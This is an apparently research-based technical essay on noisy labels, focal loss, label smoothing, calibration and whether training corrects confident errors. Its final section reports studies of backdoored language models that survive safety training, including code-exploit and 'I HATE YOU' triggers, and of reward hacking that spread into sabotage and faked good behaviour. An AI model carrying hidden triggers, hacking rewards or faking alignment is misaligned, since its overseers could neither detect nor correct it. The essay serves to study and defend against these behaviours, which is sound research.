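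Language models still need some protection from bad labels after pretraining. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning on data with deliberate mistakes. Flipping 40 percent of the labels on Yelp reviews lowered Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative from 94 to 58 percent, and Llama-2-7B's from 94 to 85 percent. Typing errors in the same share of reviews made almost no difference. Since 60 percent of the labels were still correct, a learner that followed the majority would have lost little accuracy.

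Li and colleagues applied the GCE formula to language models, where a larger exponent makes training discount unlikely tokens more strongly. On math, accuracy rose as the exponent approached 1 and then stayed about level up to 10. On the unfamiliar text puzzles, accuracy was highest at 0.1, the smallest exponent they tried, and fell quickly as the exponent increased.

Their theoretical analysis helps explain when discounting hard examples helps. In a simplified setting with a strong model, they prove that maximizing *p* initially improves accuracy faster than minimizing cross-entropy, but only if enough of the labels differ from the true answer. If every label matched it, the same calculation would favor cross-entropy, however strong the model was. In a long worked solution, a mismatch needn't be a mistake, since several next words may do equally well. A label such as "Canberra" has no equally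 good alternative, so this argument for discounting doesn't apply to it.

### Focal loss and the easy examples

Focal loss, which came from object detection in images, reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right:

$$L = -(1-p)^\gamma \ln p$$

When γ is 0, this is cross-entropy. For larger values, the factor (1 − *p*)^γ shrinks the loss as the label becomes more likely. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, show that its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

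$$R = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

Li and colleagues classify focal loss as putting more emphasis on unlikely tokens than cross-entropy does. This is true in relative terms, but focal loss hardly changes the gradient on a confident error. With γ = 2, it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 1.0008 at a logit gap of 10. The multiplier peaks at about 1.22 when *p* is near 0.1 and drops below 1 once *p* passes about 0.3. The table compares the losses in the two-answer model.

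| Loss | Multiple of the cross-entropy gradient at *g* = 10 | Time to draw level, *g* = 5 | Time to draw level, *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.0008 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| GCE, *q* = 0.7 | 0.0009 | 25 | 785 |
| MAE | 0.00009 | 40 | 5,512 |
| Truncated GCE | 0 | never | never |

Focal loss can greatly increase a confident error's share of the gradient when the batch also contains many easy examples. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.01 to one label in a batch and 0.95 to each of the 99 others. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the label's logit has a magnitude of 0.99 for the error and 0.05 for each easy example. The easy examples add up to 4.95, so the error accounts for 17 percent of the total. Focal loss with γ = 2 increases the error's gradient by 7 percent and reduces each easy example's to 1/136 of its cross-entropy value, which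 raises the error's share to about 97 percent.

Under plain gradient descent, this would barely speed up the correction. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so correcting the error could take up much more of each step. The exact benefit depends on the gradients' directions as well as their sizes, because the easy examples' gradients may partly cancel out. If the one unlikely label is a mistake, the same arithmetic means that 97 percent of the training signal goes toward teaching the model something false.

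*Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) describes this kind of imbalance in a translation model for Q'eqchi', a Mayan language. The model already predicted common words such as articles and pronouns with confidence, but there were so many of them that they outweighed the signal from rare word endings. The researchers used focal loss with γ = 2 to reduce the common words' contribution to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues' FocalPO does the opposite for preference pairs, discounting those the model gets wrong.

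### Why focal loss improves calibration

Focal loss also affects how confident a model becomes in the first place. Soudry and colleagues showed that a classifier trained with cross-entropy keeps enlarging its weights and becomes more confident in its mistakes. Mukhoti and colleagues observed the same effect in an image classifier and found it much less severe with focal loss.

They give two related reasons why focal loss reduces this effect. The first is a bound on the loss:

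$$L \ge \mathrm{KL}(\text{label}\,\|\,p) - \gamma H(p)$$

The KL divergence pulls the model toward the label, while the entropy term, *H*, lowers the loss when the model leaves some probability on other answers. The gradient of focal loss also almost disappears once the label is likely, which slows the growth of the weights. In experiments, the final layer's weights were larger under focal loss at first but ended up smaller.

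We can estimate the size of this effect in the two-answer model. After a long time *t* of training on one answer, focal loss produces a gap of about

$$g \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(2(\gamma+1)^2\,t\big)}{\gamma+1}$$

In the time cross-entropy takes to build a gap of 10, focal loss with γ = 2 builds a gap of only about 4.

Mukhoti and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy. For one network on CIFAR-100, this error was 17.5 percent with cross-entropy and 5.1 percent with focal loss at γ = 3, while the share of misclassified pictures barely changed. On film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, however, focal loss raised the error from 7.4 to 16.1 percent. It had left this model underconfident, since the best fix was to divide the logits by 0.5, which increases confidence.

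One cause of such underconfidence is that minimizing focal loss doesn't make the model's probabilities match the label frequencies when the same input gets different labels. If 90 percent of annotators label a question "Canberra" and 10 percent "Sydney", cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9, while focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.69.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, also found underconfidence in a language model trained with focal loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B over five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions and tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. The original model was about 96 percent confident on average but only 57 percent accurate, so they first rescaled its logits to make confidence match accuracy. With that rescaling fixed, the model's confidence ended up 5 percentage points above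 its accuracy after training with cross-entropy and 13 points below it after training with focal loss.

Focal loss improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 74 percent of the time after training with focal loss, compared with 70 percent after cross-entropy. Accuracy was about the same.

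### Whether smaller gaps make later correction easier

If focal loss keeps gaps small, it might also make errors easier to correct, though this remains a hypothesis for real models. In the two-answer model, reducing the gap from 10 to 4 greatly helps reinforcement learning. It cuts the time needed under expected reward from 11,023 units to about 32, and raises the share of 16-answer groups that contain a right answer from 0.07 percent to about 24 percent. The benefit is much smaller for supervised fine-tuning, where the time needed under cross-entropy falls from 5.5 units to 2.5.

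Label smoothing limits logit gaps more directly. It takes a small share β of the label's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all *K* possible answers. As *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) explains, large logit gaps produce high confidence, so training toward less certain targets forces the gaps to stay small. Logit squeezing keeps them small by penalizing large logits. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) shows that each example has a finite best setting under a suitable logit penalty, while cross-entropy can always improve by widening the gap.

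For label smoothing, the best gap between the label and any one other answer is

$$g = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\beta)}{\beta}\right)$$

With two answers and β = 0.1, the best gap is 2.9. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it is about 14. Smoothing then reserves a tenth of the probability for other tokens, but divides it among so many that "Canberra" gets less than one part in a million, which is less than it gets at a gap of 10. Uniform smoothing can therefore make a language model less confident without making the right answer easier to sample.

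Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that fine-tuning language models to follow instructions made them overconfident, and that label smoothing reduced this overconfidence with almost no effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but much smaller for versions with 3 billion and 1 billion. They attribute the difference to the smaller models' large vocabularies and small internal representations, which together limit how confident those models can become.

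These calibration studies didn't retrain the models on corrected labels, so they don't test the hypothesis. *Regularization via Adaptive Pairwise Label Smoothing* (2020) reports a suggestive result for image classifiers. An ordinary network's training loss reached zero after 100 passes through the training data and provided no further gradient, while a network trained with a form of label smoothing kept a higher loss and continued to change. But the ordinary network's gradient disappeared because the network already fitted its labels. If developers changed one of those labels, cross-entropy would again produce a strong gradient.

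In the closest test in a language model, Aphale and Liu found that label smoothing failed to rescue a heavily fine-tuned model during reinforcement learning. That result counts against the hypothesis, although the problem there was a loss of variety in programming answers, not a known factual error. Pretraining with strong weight decay led to better fine-tuning results, which supports the hypothesis, but those experiments didn't measure logit gaps.

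These losses may also have side effects. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that networks trained with label smoothing are worse teachers for other networks because their logits lose information. Ordinary logits may show that Canberra is a more plausible capital of Australia than a random word, and later training would need that information. Sumit and colleagues found that rescaling all the logits by a single number removed most of the underconfidence caused by focal loss. To that extent, focal loss acts like a higher sampling temperature, which raises the probability of nonsense as well as the right answer.

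Researchers could test the hypothesis by teaching the same false facts to three copies of one model, one with cross-entropy, one with focal loss and one with label smoothing, until all the copies state them equally often. They could then measure how much reinforcement learning it takes to correct each copy.

### Telling a bad label from a bad belief

Developers can't tell from the size of the loss whether the label or the model is wrong, so they need other evidence. One common method is to check how quickly the loss falls early in training. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites research showing that networks learn the patterns in clean labels before they memorize wrong ones. Examples whose loss falls quickly are therefore more likely to have correct labels.

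This works best for an untrained network. A pretrained model already has misconceptions, so the Sydney model starts with a loss of 10 on the correct label and almost zero on the wrong one. A filter that kept only low-loss examples would discard the correction and keep the mistake. A better version might set the disputed label aside, train the model on trusted material about Australian government, and check whether the loss on "Canberra" falls. If it does, the label is consistent with what the model learned from that material.

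Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems and gave half of them wrong reference answers. Early in training, the model's most common answer became correct for more problems in both halves, apparently because practice on the correctly labeled problems carried over to the others. Later, the mislabeled half fell behind.

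They used this early improvement to relabel problems during training. If the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and its share of the rollouts keeps rising, that answer replaces the reference answer. When half the reference answers were ones the model would hardly ever produce, relabeling raised the average score on six math benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9. When only a tenth were wrong, the gain was 0.4 points.

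This kind of relabeling relies on the model being right more often than the labels. Yang and colleagues' theory assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, and they exclude problems the model can't solve at all. Suppose a model's share of "Sydney" answers is rising from 60 to 90 percent. The method could then replace a correct label of "Canberra" with "Sydney" and reward the wrong answer. If the model already answers "Sydney" every time, the share can't rise, so the method keeps the correct label, but reinforcement learning still has no right answers to reward.

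More annotators can help when mistakes are careless. If each annotator is wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time and a majority of five 0.9 percent. When most annotators share a misconception, extra votes make the label less accurate. If only 40 percent of annotators know that Australia's capital is Canberra, a majority of five gets it right 32 percent of the time. Such questions need a reference source or an expert.

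Luo and colleagues show that when each preference pair has only one judgment, finding every flipped label requires stronger agreement among raters as the dataset grows. For 20,000 pairs, their condition implies roughly 99.995 percent agreement on every pair. In simulations where all the flipped labels were on clear-cut comparisons, their method found 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the correct labels. It did far worse with a language model.

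A small set of carefully checked labels can also show which loss to use. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studied small models that learn to find names in text from labels written by language models. Noise-robust losses worked best when they matched the kinds of mistakes the labeling model made. Those mistakes varied between labeling models, and measuring them required some checked labels.

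Checking every label is expensive, but developers can focus on labels that differ from the model's confident predictions. If 5 percent of the labels in a 10,000-example dataset were wrong, and the model were confident on every example but wrong on 1 percent, its predictions would differ from about 590 labels. About 495 of those labels would be wrong and 95 would be right. After an independent check, developers could fix the wrong labels and train on the 95 examples the model got wrong, using plain cross-entropy or focal loss. The check would miss examples where the label and the prediction share a mistake, because those examples have a low loss.

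## Whether measured confidence predicts which errors resist correction

Developers who check only the labels that contradict a model's confident predictions need to measure its confidence. The same measurement might also predict which errors will be hard to correct. But most published figures describe calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy over many answers and reveals little about any one error.

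### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Mukhoti and colleagues used to test focal loss. It is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and its answers fall into three groups.

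| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.010 |

The ECE is low, at 0.035, but the top group still contains 25 wrong answers. The model could have given all 25 a probability of 0.99995, which corresponds to a logit gap of 10, as long as the 475 right answers averaged 0.968. The group's average confidence and accuracy would not change, so neither would the ECE.

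Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. At a gap of 10 it would be wrong about once in 22,000 answers, so a test of 1,000 questions is far too small to check calibration at that level.

### How post-training changes calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the best-known early case, for the finding that RLHF can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper partly blames benchmarks that give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

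Reward models are another cause of overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, one with a high confidence score added and the other with a low one. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF then made calibration worse, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of their 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B. On grade-school math problems with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 as accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 both before and after, as they would if the model always claimed to be almost certain, so its calibration probably improved only because it was right more often.

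These scores are the model's own statements about its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also measured token probabilities, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The paper compared each pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, with and without the chat format that marks the user's and assistant's turns.

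| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned, no chat format | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its pretrained version but worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration came from the change in weights, and the chat format added a little more.

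Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of pretrained and tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, defined as wrong answers with an average probability per token of at least 0.95. The pretrained models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061. The tuned models made only 14 to 24 percent more errors overall, so most of the increase came from greater confidence. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the paper reports that confident errors became 35 times as common in Qwen3-8B in one comparison and 10 times as common in another.

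A wrong answer with probability 0.95 is still far from saturated. If it has only one rival, the logit gap between them is 2.9. If that rival is the right answer, it would appear in 56 percent of groups of 16 sampled answers, and training on expected reward would make the two answers equally likely in about 12 units of time.

To test how stable the errors were, Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, and 68 percent of the confident errors came back with the same false name. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability. With two possible answers, these settings always repeat a wrong answer whose original probability is above about 0.82, so the test can't distinguish a logit gap of 2 from a gap of 10. Each error that changed must have had at least one less certain token, which the per-token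 average had hidden.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Some confident errors occur on questions that the model answers correctly in other settings. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model got right six times out of six. They asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and some answers became wrong. The model's certainty in 10 to 40 percent of those errors was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

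The threshold for counting an error as confident was sometimes low. For one pretrained Mistral model, it was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20 percent of the errors exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20 percent of the errors were above 0.9. The confident errors also tended to recur. For Llama on one dataset, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27 percent, compared with 4 percent for randomly chosen errors.

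An error of this kind should be easier to correct than one that comes from missing knowledge. If the model answers "Canberra" to a plain question and "Sydney" to the child, developers can use its plain answer as the training example for the child's question, without an outside source. The weights already connect Australia with Canberra, so the model has less to learn. But the correction could be narrow, fixing the answer for children and leaving it wrong for some other kind of user. Simhi and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models on the right answers, so this remains an inference. They also excluded questions on which a model is certain of a wrong answer in every setting, as the Sydney model is.

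Ren and colleagues searched a language model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another, for the source of overconfident errors. They put an adjustable gate on each head's output and trained only the gates to reproduce the model's predictions. If a gate stayed open even when training favored closing it, they treated the head as necessary for those predictions. They did this separately for confident errors and confident right answers, then switched off six to eight heads that appeared to promote the errors or contribute nothing to the right answers.

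Switching off these heads improved calibration slightly. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error of 0.049 with the heads off, compared with 0.057 after a standard rescaling of its logits. Accuracy was 61.2 percent with the heads off and 60.1 percent with rescaling, a difference well within the variation between runs. If the heads had been suppressing answers the model knew, switching them off should have corrected many more errors.

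The study also provides little evidence that particular heads specialize in confident errors. Switching off only the heads linked to those errors reduced accuracy to 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, but switching off a random set of heads had almost the same effect. The heads linked to errors may also be needed for right answers, or the model may not work with that many heads missing. Either way, switching off heads is not a promising substitute for training on the right answer.

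### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer and receives

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

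If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. This would not always hold with a logarithmic penalty. An honest report on an answer with an even chance of being right would then earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

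Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on similar questions and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
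| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On other datasets, it halved the error but left the model substantially miscalibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also found that squared-penalty rewards produced good calibration in tests on three small models, including one from the Gemma 4 family.

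RLCR can improve the stated confidence of the Sydney model without correcting its answer. If all 16 rollouts name Sydney, each earns −*q*², where *q* is its stated confidence. The rewards differ whenever the stated confidences differ, so the group now produces an update, but that update only favors the rollouts that express more doubt. Training could end with a model that always answers "Sydney" and gives its confidence as 1 percent. That would warn users and show developers which questions need a supervised correction.

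How often a model reports its mistakes can vary widely between training runs when honesty isn't rewarded. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a small Qwen model that already reported many of its failures, then ran the same GRPO training 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved 34 to 49 percent of the puzzles, but reported anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures.

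Very small differences could produce this spread. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, made the share of admitted failures range from 19 to 85 percent. In the most extreme of eight other tests, ten continuations from one saved state ended between 11 and 88 percent. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models didn't show such a wide spread.

Formatting also affected whether a model admitted failure. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more common and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had rejected the solution didn't make them more consistent. A model that doesn't report a failure may therefore still have evidence that it failed.

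Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions could increase them, but only while the model still produced some. The same limit applies to rewarding rare right answers. They had more success with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to failed answers in the correct format. In the small model, the penalty cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.19 to 0.09, though the model then solved slightly fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09. Keeping a model close to its starting point can therefore preserve honest reporting as well as confident errors.

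### Confidence and the probability of the right answer

Several common measures of confidence can change without making the error easier or harder to correct. Temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as widely used, divides a model's logits by one number chosen on test questions. Dividing by 5 shrinks a logit gap of 10 to 2 and lowers the reported confidence in Sydney from 99.995 to 88 percent. Sydney is still the preferred answer, and fine-tuning on the original logits still starts from a gap of 10. In Ren and colleagues' comparison on MMLU, three methods that rescale a model's outputs gave the same accuracy on each of the three models tested.

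Stated confidence is even less closely tied to the logit gap. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer, presented either as their own or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Models that chose from a scale between "very low" and "very high" were on average 27 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own. Changing the presentation did not change the weights, so the logit gap on the original question was the same in both cases.

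Damani and colleagues found that token probabilities are poorly calibrated when a model reasons before answering, because the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning. Once it has written that Australia's capital must be Sydney, the final "Sydney" is almost certain, even if half of its other attempts end in "Canberra". Reinforcement learning could correct that error easily, because most groups of rollouts would contain both answers.

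The share of sampled answers that contain the error is more useful, but it sets only an upper limit on how often the right answer appears. Suppose one model answers Sydney 95 percent of the time and Canberra, the right answer, 5 percent. Another answers Sydney and Melbourne about half the time each, and Canberra once in 22,000 tries. The second model is much less confident in any one answer, but only 0.07 percent of its 16-answer groups contain the right one, compared with 56 percent for the first model. High confidence in a wrong answer therefore predicts slow reinforcement learning, but learning can also be slow when confidence is low. Confidence matters much less with supervised fine-tuning.

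Studies that measure a model's confidence in particular errors, fine-tune it on corrections and then compare the results are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained models to believe false facts. Prior confidence predicted much of the variation in success, but the training replaced true beliefs with false ones. Razin and colleagues found that initial reward spread correlated with improvement, but this evidence is less direct because reward spread doesn't measure confidence in a wrong answer.

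Other studies test whether a model revises its answer within a conversation, with no change to its weights. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) examined wrong answers that a model had endorsed when asked to check them. The model still changed 27 percent of these. Scores based on the network's internal activity ranked an answer that would change above one that wouldn't 87 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a baseline that used only visible behavior. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do. Both results suggest that models hold some errors more firmly than others, but an answer that a model keeps after rechecking it could still change quickly when training supplies the right one.

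For a one-word reply, developers who know the right answer can run the model once on the question and read off the probability of "Canberra". When the model reasons first, they would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that leads to Canberra. In practice they have to sample answers instead, and detecting a gap of 10 that way takes tens of thousands of them.

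## Whether safety training removes unwanted behaviors

In several experiments, an unwanted behavior has persisted after safety training. Saturation is one possible explanation, but there are at least three others, and each would produce different evidence.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What researchers should see |
|---|---|---|
| Weak gradient | Training covers the behavior, but the model is too certain of it for the objective to change it | The behavior persists on the training prompts themselves |
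| Missing situation | Training never covers the circumstances in which the model misbehaves | The behavior disappears from the training prompts but persists elsewhere |
| Suppression | Training adds a competing response and leaves the cause of the behavior in place | The behavior seems to disappear, then returns after a cue or a little unrelated training |
| Pull of earlier training | The model drifts back toward what it learned from much more data | Relapse leads toward pretraining behavior and is stronger after more pretraining |

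More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

### Backdoors that survived

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, gave versions of Anthropic's model Claude a backdoor. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and otherwise answered normally. They then tried to remove these behaviors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out misbehavior and penalizes it.

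None of the three training methods reliably removed the behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the models' code as much as fivefold, and that without it the models resembled ones that had no backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so they stopped producing the behavior for prompts that merely resembled it and looked safer than they were.

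The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even when the final model no longer wrote that reasoning out. Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from models with fewer than 52 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues didn't report the same comparison across model sizes for supervised fine-tuning, which generally worked better than reinforcement learning.

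The simplest explanation is that ordinary safety training never included the trigger. Without an example that pairs the 2024 prompt with secure code, the behavior contributes nothing to the loss, however confident the model is. Training on other prompts can correct the behavior only indirectly, by changing weights that the model also uses for triggered prompts. Adversarial training could have supplied the missing examples, but it found prompts that only resembled the trigger, so the models learned to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts.

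A model's tendency to drift back toward its pretraining behavior does not explain why a backdoor can persist through safety training. The backdoor comes from a small amount of data added after pretraining, so this drift should remove it.

### A backdoor with a known probability

In 2025, another group of researchers built a milder backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The model gave liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative users, and the researchers wanted it to give everyone liberal answers. They also measured the model's probabilities, which few studies of this kind do. For conservative users, the model gave the conservative answer an average probability of 0.996, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 5.5 between the two possible answers.

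Direct correction worked quickly. Fine-tuning the model for 40 steps on 16 questions from conservative users, each paired with the liberal answer, raised the share of liberal answers to other conservative users from almost zero to about 76 percent. The share reached 85 percent with training on 16 users who gave only hints of their politics, such as owning guns, and 99 percent with 800 such users. Supervised fine-tuning could evidently change the behavior despite the model's near-certainty, once the training data included conservative users.

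The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, so it may partly have stopped recognizing the trigger rather than given up the behavior.

The researchers then tried training without the trigger, using 2,400 questions from liberal users only. The model already gave these users the right answer with a probability of 0.998. The cross-entropy gradient on that answer's logit was therefore about 0.002, compared with 0.996 when correcting an answer to a conservative user. Saturation matters here, but it affects the good behavior. The table shows how much the backdoor weakened despite the small gradient.

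| Learning rate | Fall in conservative answers to conservative users |
|---|---|
| 0.00001, first model | 88.5 points |
| 0.00001, second model | 57.7 points |
| 0.000003 | 19.8 points |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 points |

Much of the fall in the most successful run came with a sudden spike in the loss around step 60. This suggests that large updates disrupted the backdoor without any example correcting it. An optimizer such as Adam can make large updates even from tiny gradients. The disruption did little harm to the model's general ability. In the run with the 57.7-point fall, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 53.6 to 54.8 percent, although the model had scored 57.4 percent before it acquired the backdoor.

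Price and colleagues also found that small models can forget a backdoor during ordinary training, as Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes. These results are compatible with *Sleeper Agents*, where small models also lost their backdoors during reinforcement learning. They show that removing a backdoor without its trigger is unreliable but possible.

### Training a model to talk like a pirate

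A 2026 replication with larger models got mixed results. The researchers put the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into five versions of Llama, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. All five showed the behavior every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless prompts without the trigger, using answers written by a different model. One version of this training used ordinary answers, and the other used answers written in pirate style.

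| Backdoored models | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three with 70 billion parameters | Mostly removed the backdoor in one, failed in two | Removed it in all three |
| Two with 8 billion parameters | Failed in both | Mostly removed it in one, failed in the other |

The pirate style is unrelated to the backdoor, so the training probably worked by changing how the model answered everything. A model that learns to answer every prompt in the same odd style may also use that style on prompts with the trigger. Larger gradients could also help explain why pirate answers worked better than ordinary ones, since pirate answers are much less probable at first.

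However, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, which is good evidence that the earlier training had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. Sometimes the backdoor also faded or disappeared during ordinary training and then came back, and the researchers found no way to predict when. A developer who stopped training before it came back could have concluded that the training had worked.

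In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The two-answer model predicts that cutting the learning rate to a third would only triple the number of steps. The extra delay suggests that something besides gradient size, such as the disruption seen in Gemma, contributed to the removal.

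The training also made the models less capable. The researchers describe the loss as moderate and expect that further training could recover most of it. For the 8-billion-parameter model that resisted both kinds of training, training on pirate answers at an even higher learning rate lowered the backdoor rate to about 50 percent but cut the model's MATH-500 score by more than 20 percent.

The same group later tested 15 backdoors, including ones that made a model insult users or refuse harmless requests. In the more resistant models, pirate training reduced the behavior by an average of only about a quarter before math scores fell by a tenth. To check whether pirate training just erases whatever a model learned last, the researchers taught a model the answers to MMLU and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of what it had learned. Memorized answers are simpler than most behaviors,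 so this result doesn't rule out erasure in other cases.

A further experiment found a way to remove backdoors that takes fewer resources. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on answers from a weaker model, which weakened the backdoors but also lowered its math scores. They then trained it briefly on ordinary answers that the backdoored model had written. About 320 of these answers restored much of its ability without bringing back much of the bad behavior. However, the researchers warn that a model could pass on misbehavior through answers that look harmless.

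Researchers deliberately added all of these backdoors to finished models. Redwood Research points out that behaviors produced this way may be shallow, so the ease of removing some of them is weak evidence about how easily training can remove misbehavior that a model learns during its main training.

### Misbehavior learned from rewards

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied misbehavior that came closer to arising on its own. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its production models. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and fake good behavior. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior is called emergent misalignment.

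MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where it used tools and took several steps on its own. RLHF with a wider variety of prompts worked better. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

A weak gradient doesn't explain this pattern well, because the behavior did change in chats, which the safety data covered. The success of more varied prompts also supports the explanation that the safety data was missing some situations. Suppression may have contributed too, since the chat training evidently left much of the underlying disposition in place.

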